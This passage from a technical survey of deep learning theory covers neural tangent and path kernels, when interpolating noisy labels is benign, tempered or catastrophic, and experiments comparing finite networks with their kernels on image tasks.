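On 90 small real datasets, Geifman and colleagues found that the tangent kernel had an average accuracy of 81.95 per cent, compared with 81.74 per cent for a Laplace kernel adjusted to grow with the lengths of the inputs as the tangent kernel does. On SUSY, a physics dataset with five million training examples, both kernels scored 87.67 out of 100 on a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks examples. But a similarly adjusted Gaussian kernel scored 81.46 and 87.69 on the same tests, so similar accuracy is weak evidence of a special relationship between the Laplace and tangent kernels.

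### Does this explain how easily networks fit random labels?

Geifman and colleagues say their theorem explains why Laplace kernel machines and ReLU networks fitted random labels fairly quickly in the 2018 comparison. Patterns with small eigenvalues take longer to fit, so gradient descent needs on the order of kᵈ steps to fit a pattern of frequency k with either the Laplace or the tangent kernel, but exponentially many with the Gaussian. This would account for the Gaussian's slowness on random labels, which vary a lot at high frequencies. The theorem also makes precise a guess by Belkin and colleagues that the speed of fitting depends on the type of non-smoothness.

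However, the theorem doesn't fully explain the actual experiments. Geifman and colleagues write in one sentence that the 2018 paper tested the tangent kernel, but Jacot and colleagues had not yet introduced it. The 2018 paper compared kernel machines with Zhang and colleagues' networks, which had finite width. Some of those networks were convolutional, and the theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks.

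The theorem also describes only high frequencies, and in high dimensions a realistic dataset is too small to reach them. The sphere in MNIST's 784 dimensions has 784 independent patterns of frequency 1 and 307,719 of frequency 2, so 60,000 training digits are too few to distinguish all the patterns of frequency 2, let alone show how the eigenvalues fall at large k. The rates may become relevant if the images effectively occupy far fewer dimensions, but the theorem assumes inputs on the full sphere. The theorem makes the resemblance between Laplace kernels and ReLU networks less surprising, but it doesn't predict how many epochs either will take.

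### Kernels that depend on the training path

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, dropped the requirement of large width altogether. His starting point is the update rule above, which holds at every moment of training if one uses the tangent kernel Kₜ for the weights at that time t. Adding up infinitely small steps over the whole of training gives, for squared error,

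f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ rᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt,

where rᵢ(t) = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) is the remaining error on training example i. This formula is exact for any differentiable model.

To make it look like a kernel machine, Domingos defined the path kernel as the tangent kernel added up over training, K_path(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt. He then multiplied and divided each term by it:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) K_path(x, xᵢ).

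The weight aᵢ(x) is an average of the remaining error rᵢ(t) over time, with each moment weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ). It therefore depends on the new input x, whereas the weights of an ordinary kernel machine are fixed numbers. Domingos acknowledged this difference but thought the aᵢ played a similar role.

The weights in Domingos's result can depend on the input x, so the result does not make the network an ordinary kernel machine. A network might train on a single example in two stages of equal length, with a remaining error of 1 in the first stage and 0.2 in the second. Suppose new input A has a tangent-kernel similarity of 1 to the training example in the first stage and 0 in the second, while new input B has 0 and then 1. Both inputs have the same path-kernel similarity to the example, but training raises the output by 1 at A and by 0.2 at B. An ordinary kernel machine using the path kernel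 would have one fixed weight for the example, so it would change both outputs equally. If the weights may depend on x in any way, every function f has this form. With a Gaussian kernel K, one can set a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) and all the other weights to zero. Any content in Domingos's result must therefore come from the specific weights and kernel that training produces.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, also found the input-dependent weights hard to interpret and preferred to leave the result as an integral. They read the theorem as showing that the network's rate of change is a kernel machine at each moment, with a kernel that varies over time. They extended the formula to steps of finite size, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the step size for a given total training time. In simple tasks, the tangent kernel helped them understand a network's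 predictions. In the harder task of recovering a shape from its boundary, the networks failed on shapes too different from the training examples. They considered this failure consistent with Domingos's view, although a model can fail in this way without being a kernel machine.

Training in practice uses random batches and often an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, derived versions of the formula for SGD, Adam and two other optimisers. These versions give the network's output averaged over the random batches, with an error on the order of the step size. For Adam, the kernel weights some gradient directions more than others, and these weightings change during training. The derivations assume smooth functions, which excludes ReLU networks. Guo and colleagues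 state that the equivalence with a fixed kernel does not hold at finite width.

Domingos thought his theorem cast doubt on the idea that deep networks discover new representations of their data, because their features are just the gradients of a function chosen in advance. But those gradients depend on the current weights, which depend on the training labels. In the one-weight model with c = 1, the tangent-kernel similarity between x = 2 and the training input rises from 2 to 4 during training if the label is 1, and from 2 to 6 if the label is 2. Similarly, in experiments by Guo and colleagues, the kernel came to reflect the classes and aligned more closely with the labels during training.

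A classical kernel machine has a fixed kernel and weights K⁻¹y, so doubling every label doubles every prediction, whereas in the one-weight model doubling the label raises the prediction from 3 to 8. The minimum-norm property also requires a fixed kernel, since the kernel defines the norm that the interpolant minimises. With a path kernel, one can calculate the similarities only after training the network, so the formula can describe how a trained network arrived at its predictions but can't be used to work them out in advance.

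## When does fitting noise exactly harm predictions?

Minimum-norm interpolants and networks trained to an exact fit reproduce every wrong label in their training sets. How much this harms predictions at new inputs depends on how far each wrong label's influence extends.

### Errors that stay close to the wrong labels

The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training input. As the training set grows, these two inputs get so close that the training label is in effect a second draw from the new input's label distribution. If labels there are wrong with probability p, the prediction disagrees with the new label whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, which has probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.1 the error is 18 per cent, compared with a Bayes risk of 10 per cent. Cover and Hart (1967) proved in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* that with unlimited data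 the error is at most twice the Bayes risk. According to Belkin, the one-nearest-neighbour rule was until recently the only common interpolating method with a guarantee for noisy data.

More data shrinks the region around each wrong label but adds more wrong labels, so they still determine the predictions in a fraction p of the space. A method can do better only if wrong labels affect smaller regions than correct ones.

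Simplicial interpolation, which Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) analysed in *Overfitting or Perfect Fitting?*, fits a wrong label exactly, but in high dimensions the label changes the sign of the prediction in only a small part of the region around it. The method divides the space between training inputs into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) with those inputs at the corners, and the prediction varies linearly across each simplex. Suppose the correct label is +1 everywhere, but one corner of a simplex is labelled −1. The prediction is then negative only in a half-size copy of the simplex at that corner. In d dimensions, this copy has 2⁻ᵈ of the simplex's volume, which is half on a line, a quarter in a triangle and about a thousandth in ten dimensions.

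Squared error falls more slowly as the dimension d grows. If every label has independent noise of variance σ², the noise adds an average of 2σ²/(d + 2) to the squared error inside a simplex. In ten dimensions this is still a sixth of the noise variance, although a single wrong label hardly ever changes the sign of a prediction. More data doesn't reduce either figure. It only shrinks the simplices, and making them small in high dimensions takes an enormous amount of data.

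Other schemes fit every label and still converge to the optimum. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra studied one, and Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (*Does Data Interpolation Contradict Statistical Optimality?*, 2018) proved that such a scheme can reach the best possible convergence rate for regression. It predicts a weighted average of the k nearest labels, with weights 1/distance^α. A training input's weight grows without limit as the new input approaches it, so the prediction approaches that training input's label.

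Suppose that α = 1 and that one neighbour has the wrong label while nine others, all at distance 1, have the right one. The prediction is wrong only if the mislabelled neighbour is closer than 1/9. With 99 correct neighbours, it must be closer than 1/99. If k grows with the training set, but more slowly, the neighbours keep getting closer while the share of inputs that the noise affects goes to zero.

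Proofs for these methods show that fitting noise exactly can be harmless. But the methods compute predictions directly from the labels, whereas kernel machines and networks are trained by minimising a training error, so the proofs don't apply to them.

### Hiding noise in many weak directions

*Benign overfitting* is the usual name for cases where an interpolating model's error approaches the Bayes risk as the data grow. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for minimum-norm linear regression. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. After setting aside the k strongest directions, one can measure the rest with two "effective ranks":

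rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of directions. If a few of them dominate, both are small. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where n is the number of examples and b is a constant. Up to constant factors, the label noise then adds

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

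to the expected squared error. If k* is a sizeable fraction of n, or if no k qualifies, the noise adds at least a fixed fraction of σ².

For example, take 1,000 training examples, ten strong directions of variance 1 and different sets of weak directions, with b = 1 for simplicity.

| Weak directions | r₁₀ | R₁₀ | k*/n + n/R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 with variance 0.0001 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.02 |
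| 5,000 with variance 0.002 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.21 |
| Each with half the variance of the one before | 2 | 3 | No k qualifies |

In the first row, the weak part of each training input has a squared length of about 10. The model can fit an error e in one label by adding e/10 times that input's weak part to its weights, which changes its prediction for that input by e. The weak part of a new input is nearly perpendicular to that of the training input, so the same change typically moves the new prediction by only 0.003e. A thousand such changes with random signs add about 0.01σ² to the squared error, which is the n/R term. Estimating the ten strong coefficients from noisy data adds the other 0.01σ².

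The total variance of the weak directions must also not be too large. Together, these directions act like a ridge penalty on the strong ones. Here the penalty is 10, which is small compared with the 1,000 examples, so it shrinks the strong coefficients by about 1 per cent. If each weak direction had variance 0.1, the penalty would be 10,000, and the model would lose about 90 per cent of the signal.

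Both requirements are hard to satisfy when the variances stay fixed as n grows. If λₖ falls like a power of k, even slightly faster than 1/k, overfitting is not benign. It is benign if λₖ falls like 1/(k ln²(k + 1)), where the logarithmic factor makes the sum of the variances barely finite. If the number of dimensions can grow faster than n, many more patterns of variances work, including ones that fall rapidly but have the same small amount added in every direction. Bartlett and colleagues therefore regard a high but finite dimension as the typical setting for benign overfitting. They caution that their theorem assumes inputs built from independent components, which the features of a neural tangent kernel are not.

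### The ridge that a curved kernel supplies

Liang and Rakhlin (2018), in *Just Interpolate*, found a related effect in kernel machines when the number of input dimensions d grows in proportion to n. One of their kernels is K(x, z) = exp(2t), where t = ⟨x, z⟩/d. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 independent coordinates of variance 1. For two different inputs, t is typically about 0.01 in size, so the kernel is almost the straight line 1 + 2t. For an input paired with itself, t is about 1, where the line would give 3 but the kernel gives 7.39.

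The kernel matrix is therefore nearly that of a linear model with an extra 4.39 on the diagonal, which is where ridge regression adds its penalty. The interpolant fits every label but behaves much like ridge regression away from the training points. A linear kernel has no curvature, so it doesn't add this extra diagonal term.

Nobody tunes this built-in penalty, so it can be too small or too large. Liang and Rakhlin calculated their error bounds for three patterns of input variance, with five times as many examples as dimensions. As the penalty rose from 0.005 to 0.75, the variance bound fell from 14.3 to 0.19, but the bias bound rose from 0.08 to 1.6.

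They also trained kernel machines to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart, with ridge penalties from 0 to 1.28. For nearly every pair, a penalty of zero gave the lowest squared test error. MNIST has very few wrong labels, so this result supports interpolation on clean data but doesn't show how well it works on noisy data.

### What goes wrong in a fixed dimension

Collecting more photographs doesn't increase the number of pixels in each one, so it is also natural to ask what happens when n grows and d stays fixed. For standard kernel machines the answer is unfavourable. Rakhlin and Zhai proved that Laplace interpolation of noisy labels does not converge to the optimum in a fixed dimension, even if one chooses the kernel's width after seeing the data. Buchholz (2022) has a similar result in *Kernel Interpolation in Sobolev Spaces Is Not Consistent in Low Dimensions*. (Sobolev spaces are function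 spaces with norms like the Laplace kernel's.)

*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit, 2022) extends the conclusion to a broad class of kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, including the Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy kernels. The training inputs form an evenly spaced grid on a circle, or on a product of circles in higher dimensions. Again, no choice of kernel width makes the interpolating predictor consistent.

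A simplified case shows why. On N evenly spaced points, a wave of frequency ℓ takes the same values as waves of frequency ℓ + N, ℓ + 2N and so on. These waves fit the data equally well, so the interpolant divides each pattern in the labels among them in proportion to the kernel's strength at each frequency. With a wide kernel, nearly all of the pattern goes to the lowest-frequency wave. A narrow kernel might divide it equally among M waves. This reduces the noise's mean square between the grid points to 1/M of its original value, but it also reduces the true function's amplitude at the right frequency to 1/M of its original value.

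| Waves sharing each pattern | Error from noise, as a share of σ² | Error from distorting the true function, as a share of its mean square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The total never falls below the smaller of the noise variance and the function's mean square. In the original space, a very narrow kernel confines the noise to spikes at the training points, but it does the same to the signal, so the prediction drops to zero between them.

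Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025) report in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* that researchers have proved the same kind of failure for several classes of neural tangent kernels. *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly* (2023) and *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) belong to the same line of work.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

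Mallinar, Belkin and colleagues sorted methods by the limit of their expected error as the sample size n grows in a fixed dimension. Overfitting is benign if the limit is the Bayes risk. It is tempered if the limit is finite but higher than the Bayes risk and, in classification, also better than guessing. It is catastrophic if squared error goes to infinity or classification error reaches the level of guessing. For example, one nearest neighbour is tempered, and many models at the peak of double descent are catastrophic.

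For kernel machines, Mallinar and colleagues used a formula that physicists and statisticians had derived for the expected squared error. It gives each eigenfunction of the kernel a "learnability" between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of that pattern the machine picks up. Without a ridge penalty, the learnabilities always add up to n. With unlimited data, the error approaches the noise variance multiplied by

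n / (n − sum of squared learnabilities).

The factor is therefore close to 1 if the machine learns a great many patterns slightly, and huge if it learns about n patterns almost completely. With n = 1,000:

| Patterns learned | Learnability of each | Sum of squares | Noise multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.01 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 2 |
| 1,010 | 0.99 | 990 | About 100 |

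The speed at which a kernel's eigenvalues fall determines which row it resembles. If the i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−α) with α > 1, the error tends to ασ², so overfitting is tempered. If the eigenvalues fall faster than any power, as the Gaussian kernel's do, overfitting is catastrophic. Adding any fixed positive amount to the diagonal of the kernel matrix makes the fit benign, but it no longer interpolates. Mallinar and colleagues were not aware of any well-known kernel whose eigenvalues fall slowly enough for benign interpolation in a fixed dimension.

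For the Laplace kernel and the tangent kernels of ReLU networks, α = 1 + 1/d, where d is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. The excess squared error should then be σ²/d. This formula treats eigenfunctions as random Gaussian variables and can be inaccurate in low dimensions. On a line it gives σ², but with dense data the Laplace interpolant approaches straight lines between neighbouring points, and the excess is exactly 2σ²/3. Mallinar and colleagues left open whether the true excess was σ²/d or some fraction of it.

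A test of the theory used inputs spread evenly over spheres, with a true function of zero and labels that were pure noise with variance 1. As the number of training points n grew, the error of a Gaussian kernel with a ridge of 0.1 fell towards zero, that of a Laplace interpolant levelled off, and that of a Gaussian interpolant started to climb. In higher dimensions, the Gaussian interpolant's error was lower for a given n and began to climb at a larger n. The Laplace interpolant's excess error fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the dimension.

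They also trained fully connected networks, with 1,024 units per layer, on a very simple task. The inputs lay on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the correct label was always +1, but a fixed share of the training labels were −1. Training continued until the squared training error was at most 0.0001. Even with as many as 360,000 training examples, the networks did not learn to answer +1 everywhere, and the added error levelled off as it had for the networks trained on images.

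Another experiment tracked the test error of networks during training. The inputs lay on a sphere in five dimensions, and each label was 1 plus noise of variance 1. Test error quickly came close to the Bayes risk, then started to rise when the training error fell below the noise variance, because from then on the network could reduce its training error only by fitting noise. At the end of training, the test error settled at a finite level above the Bayes risk. A single network can therefore move from a benign fit to a tempered one during training.

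### Do kernels and networks fall in the same class?

Fitting noise exactly also harms the predictions of very wide ReLU networks, because they train like kernel machines. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* describes a proof that, with a suitable random start, a wide enough two-layer network has nearly the same error on new data as its tangent kernel machine at every stage of training. If the network trains to an exact fit, it therefore shares the kernel machine's failure to converge, and on the sphere it should be tempered, like the Laplace kernel. The class depends on the activation function, though. With a suitable one, a wide network's tangent kernel can be almost any kernel on the sphere, including the Gaussian, which is catastrophic.

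The evidence for ordinary networks is mostly experimental and also suggests tempered overfitting. Park and colleagues cite some proofs outside the tangent-kernel setting, which show that overfitting is tempered for certain networks and that minimum-norm ReLU networks with a single input variable do not converge to the optimum. High dimension seems to help both families. Mallinar and colleagues cite a proof that interpolating two-layer networks can come close to the optimum on certain distributions if n is at most of order d.

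Methods in the same class can lose different amounts of accuracy. Mallinar and colleagues' image classifiers lost about one percentage point of accuracy for every percentage point of wrong labels, whereas their theory for kernel regression usually gives a smaller constant. They suggest that the gap comes from the difference between classification and regression. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2018 kernel machines were also classifiers and lost far less accuracy on MNIST than the networks did.

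Mallinar and colleagues also trained interpolating kernel machines on MNIST with noisy labels. The noise harmed the Laplace machines' predictions less than the Gaussian machines', but the overfitting didn't look catastrophic in either. These kernel machines classified all ten digits, while the networks trained on MNIST only separated even digits from odd ones, so the experiments don't directly measure the gap between kernel machines and networks.

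### Adding spikes on purpose

Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Spikes*, made kernel interpolation benign in a fixed dimension by adding a very narrow spike to a smooth kernel and making the spike narrower as the training set grew.

Suppose the spike has height r at distance zero and vanishes before it reaches any other training input. It then adds r only to the diagonal entries of the smooth kernel's matrix K. The weights α therefore solve (K + rI)α = y, as in ridge regression with the smooth kernel. Away from the training inputs, the predictions match those of ridge regression. At training input i, the smooth part gives yᵢ − rαᵢ and the spike adds rαᵢ, so the prediction equals yᵢ.

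In the earlier example with two points and a Laplace kernel, ridge regression with r = 1 gave weights of ±0.61 and fitted values of ±0.39. Spikes of height 1, multiplied by these weights, add ±0.61 at the two points, which brings the fitted values to exactly ±1.

This kernel avoids the trade-off on the circle because its smooth part keeps slow patterns, which contain most of the signal, at their correct frequency, and its spike spreads the rest, which is mostly noise, thinly over many frequencies. Beaglehole and colleagues' theorem requires a kernel whose strength is roughly even over the range of frequencies set by the kernel's width, so it doesn't apply here.

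The example also makes the 2018 paper's distinction between regularisation and inductive bias look less sharp. The spiky machine fits every label, so it has no regularisation in that paper's sense, but it makes the same predictions as a regularised machine at almost every new input.

For networks, Haas and colleagues obtained such kernels by adding high-frequency fluctuations to the activation function. Their guarantees cover the kernels of infinitely wide networks, and they studied finite networks only in experiments. Mücke and Steinwart had earlier added local corrections to an ordinary estimate to build interpolating ReLU networks that converge to the optimum, but they set the weights directly instead of training them.

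Park and colleagues studied two-layer networks of finite width with the standard ReLU, training only the first layer. A small fraction of the units in that layer start with ordinary random weights. The others are active at first only on tiny caps of the sphere where the inputs lie, and the caps shrink as n grows. They proved that, for inputs spread evenly over the sphere, the training error and the excess error both go to zero. In the limit of long training, the network fits the data exactly, and its predictions also approach the optimum.

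Park and colleagues illustrated the mechanism in three dimensions with the corresponding kernel. The excess error late in training was 0.143σ² with 250 examples and 0.0055σ² with 4,000. With 4,000 examples, each cap had a radius of about 0.000013, so a new input would almost never land on one.

This is far from ordinary practice. The width that the proof requires grows at least as fast as n⁸, and the training time grows roughly as n³. The network also stays close to its tangent kernel throughout training, so its spikes come from the initialisation rather than from learning. Park and colleagues leave open whether localised units can develop during training from an initialisation that doesn't depend on n.

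### Why the 2018 machines could still come close to the optimum

The negative theorems describe squared error with unlimited data in a fixed dimension. The 2018 paper measured classification error with at most 60,000 examples, mostly in hundreds of dimensions. Each of these differences favours the kernel machines.

If two classes have labels +1 and −1 and a fraction q of the labels is redrawn at random, the average label at an input is 1 − q or −(1 − q), and the noise variance σ² is 1 − (1 − q)². An interpolant predicts the wrong class only where it differs from the average label by at least 1 − q. If its excess squared error is σ²/d, as the theory gives for the Laplace kernel, the share of such inputs is at most σ²/(d(1 − q)²).

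| Labels redrawn | Noise variance | Most inputs with the wrong class, d = 15 | Most inputs with the wrong class, d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| 80% | 0.96 | No useful limit | 3.1% |

With 20 per cent of the labels redrawn, a tempered interpolant is almost as accurate as an optimal classifier, even in 15 dimensions. At 80 per cent, it could lose a lot of accuracy unless the dimension is high. The figures for MNIST's 784 dimensions are only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that the training inputs densely cover the space, and 60,000 digits are far too few to do that.

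The Gaussian kernel's theoretical limit is even further from practical sample sizes. Mallinar and colleagues trained Gaussian interpolants on inputs from a sphere of 1,000 dimensions, and the error had not started to diverge even with a million training examples. They concluded that MNIST is far too small to show catastrophic overfitting. In the 2018 comparison on MNIST, wrong labels lowered the Gaussian machine's accuracy, and adding data reduced that loss only up to a point. This plateau is consistent with tempered overfitting, but it might also be the early part of an error curve that rises only with much more data.

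## Where do neural networks behave differently from fixed kernels?

Two methods can both fit every training label and still learn very different things from the same data. The 2018 comparison could not isolate such differences, because its kernel machines and networks received different inputs and only some of the networks had architectures designed for images. A cleaner comparison is between a network and its neural tangent kernel, which corresponds to an infinitely wide version of the same architecture. If the network predicts better than this kernel, the advantage must come from the network's finite width or from how people train it in practice. The main candidate explanation is feature learning, a change during training in how the network represents its inputs.

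### Accuracy on the same images

In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) gave the first efficient method for computing the exact tangent kernel of a convolutional network. They compared networks with their kernels on CIFAR-10, using all 50,000 training images without adding altered copies. The networks had 1,024 filters per layer and were trained without weight decay or batch normalisation (a step that rescales the values inside a network). Half the architectures used global average pooling, which averages each filter's output over the whole image before the last layer. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

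| Layers | Network, no pooling | Tangent kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Tangent kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The kernel machines interpolated the training data exactly, and every network except the three-layer one without pooling reached perfect training accuracy. So nearly all the methods in the table were overfitted in the 2018 sense, and their test accuracies ranged from 60 to 84 per cent.

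The best network beat the best kernel by about six points of accuracy. The kernels won four of the ten comparisons, all with six layers or fewer. Depth helped the networks much more than the kernels. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers added almost 16 points to the network's accuracy and nothing to the kernel's. Arora and colleagues concluded that theories of infinitely wide networks can't yet fully explain why real networks succeed.

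The choice of kernel mattered even more than the choice between kernel and network. The 2018 Laplace machine was 26 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the best tangent kernel here, probably mostly because the tangent kernel has convolutional structure built in. A fixed kernel can therefore contain a good deal of knowledge about images if its designers build that knowledge in beforehand.

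### What training practice adds

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) ran a larger comparison on CIFAR-10, with 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for choosing settings. They started with networks trained by SGD with a small step size and no regularisation, the conditions under which a wide network should resemble its kernel. Then they added the usual training practices. They tuned a ridge penalty for the kernels, so the kernels did not always fit the training data exactly.

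In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) later trained kernels on a CIFAR-10 training set expanded twentyfold, to a million images, by flipping, cropping and recolouring the originals. People had long trained networks on such copies, but kernel machines could rarely use them because the kernel matrix grows with the square of the number of images. The table gives both papers' test accuracies in per cent. Myrtle is a ten-layer convolutional design with pooling.

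| Architecture | Network, plain | Tangent kernel, no copies | Network, tuned, with copies | Best kernel, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 58.3 | 69.4 | 64.1 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7 | 66.8 | 85.6 | 81.3 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.6 | 77.0 | 86.7 | 84.8 |
| Myrtle | – | – | 96.0 | 91.2 |

Under plain training, the kernels beat two of the three networks. Most of the fully connected kernel's advantage came from lower variance. When Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 fully connected networks with different random starting weights, accuracy rose to 58 per cent, matching the kernel's. A single wide network's starting weights add a random function to the kernel's prediction, and averaging removes most of it. Averaging convolutional networks with pooling raised their accuracy to about 85 per cent, well above that of their tangent kernel, so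 variance can't explain that gap.

*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found a similar division using approximate theory and experiments. In fully connected networks, finite width mostly multiplies the infinite-width kernel by a single number, and the predictions differ from those of the infinite-width network mainly in their variance. In convolutional networks, finite width also changes the average prediction, because it alters how the kernel compares different parts of an image.

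With the usual training practices and altered copies of the images, the networks outperformed the kernels in every row of the table. Two of those practices mean that training the network is no longer equivalent to fitting its tangent kernel. A large step size moves the weights beyond the region where the network is approximately linear in them. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas a ridge penalty on the tangent kernel pulls them towards their starting values, so the two favour different solutions.

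Early stopping also helped one architecture, the convolutional network without pooling, raising its accuracy from 61 per cent with weight decay alone to 76 per cent with both. By contrast, the 2018 kernel machines performed almost no better when they stopped short of fitting the training data exactly.

The Myrtle kernel's 91.2 per cent was the best result for a fixed kernel at the time, but it still made more than twice as many errors as the network. Adlam and colleagues estimated that computing the kernel for CIFAR-10 takes about 300 GPU hours, compared with less than a minute for a simple distance-based kernel.

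Neural networks do not always outperform kernels. The Myrtle kernel, trained on 1.6 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, reached 89.1 per cent accuracy on the real test images. A residual network trained on images from the same synthetic collection reached 89.0 per cent. In predicting the biological activity of molecules, a kernel derived from a graph network had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for comparable finite networks. The best published method scored 0.301.

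### How fast error falls with more data

Comparing the accuracy of neural networks and kernels at a single dataset size can mislead, because their ranking may change with more data. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) therefore measured how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. If error is proportional to n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples, a larger β means that error falls faster.

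The main task was to tell dogs from horses in synthetic CIFAR-like images. The experiment compared a Myrtle network with 64 channels in its first layer, the same network's tangent kernel at its random starting weights, and its infinite-width tangent kernel. All three used squared error and the same optimiser settings, and stopped at the lowest test error. The last two columns follow from the measured exponents.

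| Method | β | Error left after ten times as much data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 49% | 10 times as much |
| Tangent kernel, infinite width | 0.213 | 61% | 26 times as much |
| Tangent kernel, finite network | 0.185 | 65% | 42 times as much |

Because the exponents differ, the network's advantage grows with the amount of data as long as the power laws hold. The result did not depend on early stopping. When training continued until convergence, the exponents were 0.292 for the network and 0.219 for the infinite-width kernel. Changing the step size, replacing SGD with ordinary gradient descent and removing momentum also did not eliminate the network's advantage.

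Adlam and colleagues found that kernels also follow power laws, across four to five orders of magnitude of training data, with steeper slopes for more elaborate kernels. A power law alone is therefore not evidence of feature learning. In Vyas and colleagues' experiment, the evidence is the difference in slope between a network and its own kernel.

A network must eventually behave like its tangent kernel as it gets wider, so in these tasks extra width should at some point make it worse. Vyas and colleagues trained the Myrtle network on 4,000 images and found that its error first fell with width and then rose towards the kernel's. The rise was clearer on house numbers, where they used 1,000 images and up to 4,096 channels. This contradicts a simple reading of double descent in which enlarging a model never makes it worse once it can fit the data.

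The infinite-width theorem applies when a network's width is much larger than the number of training examples. In practice, the width is usually much smaller than that number, even in networks with enough weights to fit every label. The network's exponents were nearly the same at widths of 16 and 1,024 (0.276 and 0.279), so a 64-fold increase in width did not bring its scaling noticeably closer to the kernel's.

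These experiments kept the output scaling under which the kernel limit holds, so they concern feature learning that comes from finite width alone. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that the last hidden layer of large ReLU networks moves far from its starting state even under such a scaling, and suggests that dividing training into "lazy" and "feature learning" may be too simple.

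### How the kernel changes during training

Researchers can measure how a network's tangent kernel changes by computing it at different points in training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues did this for residual networks and other convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020). They treated each kernel matrix as a vector and defined the distance between two matrices as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This distance is zero if one matrix is a multiple of the other, so a change in the kernel's overall scale doesn't count.

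They also tested how well the kernel predicted at each stage:

1. Train the network normally up to some time t.
2. Replace it with its straight-line approximation at the current weights, which fixes the tangent kernel.
3. Train this linear model for the remaining time and measure its test error.

If the network were a kernel machine from the start, its kernel would perform equally well no matter when in training it was taken. Instead, the kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs, and after three or four it performed about three times better than the starting kernel. It then changed at a steady speed, and after 15 to 45 per cent of the training time it performed as well as the fully trained network.

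Fort and colleagues also copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on different random batches. Copies made after the first two or three epochs all ended in the same region of low training loss, meaning that the loss stayed low along the straight line between their final weights. Copies made earlier could end in different regions. The network therefore settles on one region during the same period in which its kernel changes fastest.

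Vyas and colleagues dispute the idea of a sudden transition from fast to slow change. In their experiment with 64,000 images, the kernel's performance hardly changed for about the first half epoch. Its test error then followed a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales for both error and time, with no slowdown before the network's training error fell below 5 per cent. They consider this compatible with Fort and colleagues' measurements. For example, if an error halves between epochs 1 and 4 and halves again between epochs 4 and 16, the improvement seems to slow down sharply on an ordinary plot, but the slope is constant on a logarithmic one. In both accounts, the kernel at the end of training is very different from the one at the start.

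Vyas and colleagues took the tangent kernel from a fully trained network and used it to fit a new model to the same training examples. The new model was about as accurate as the network, so the final kernel captures most of what the network gained in training. They then varied the number of images used to learn the kernel from 500 to about a million, while always fitting the final model to only 500. Accuracy kept improving with more images, so some of the benefit of more data comes from learning a better kernel.

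However, no single learned kernel matched the network's scaling. Kernels learned from 16,000 and 64,000 images had exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097. They predicted much better than the starting kernel on small training sets, but additional examples helped them less. Matching the network's scaling would require learning a new kernel each time the dataset grew.

### A task that a fixed kernel learns slowly

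The experiments don't show whether a better fixed kernel might have closed the gap. For some tasks, one can prove that a fixed kernel would need far more data. Suppose that each input is a list of 1,001 numbers, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the product of two of them, but the learner doesn't know which two. There are 500,500 possible pairs, each giving a different target function. Functions that multiply a few input coordinates together are called sparse parities.

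Take any kernel that treats all coordinates alike, such as the Gaussian, the Laplace or the tangent kernel of a fully connected network.

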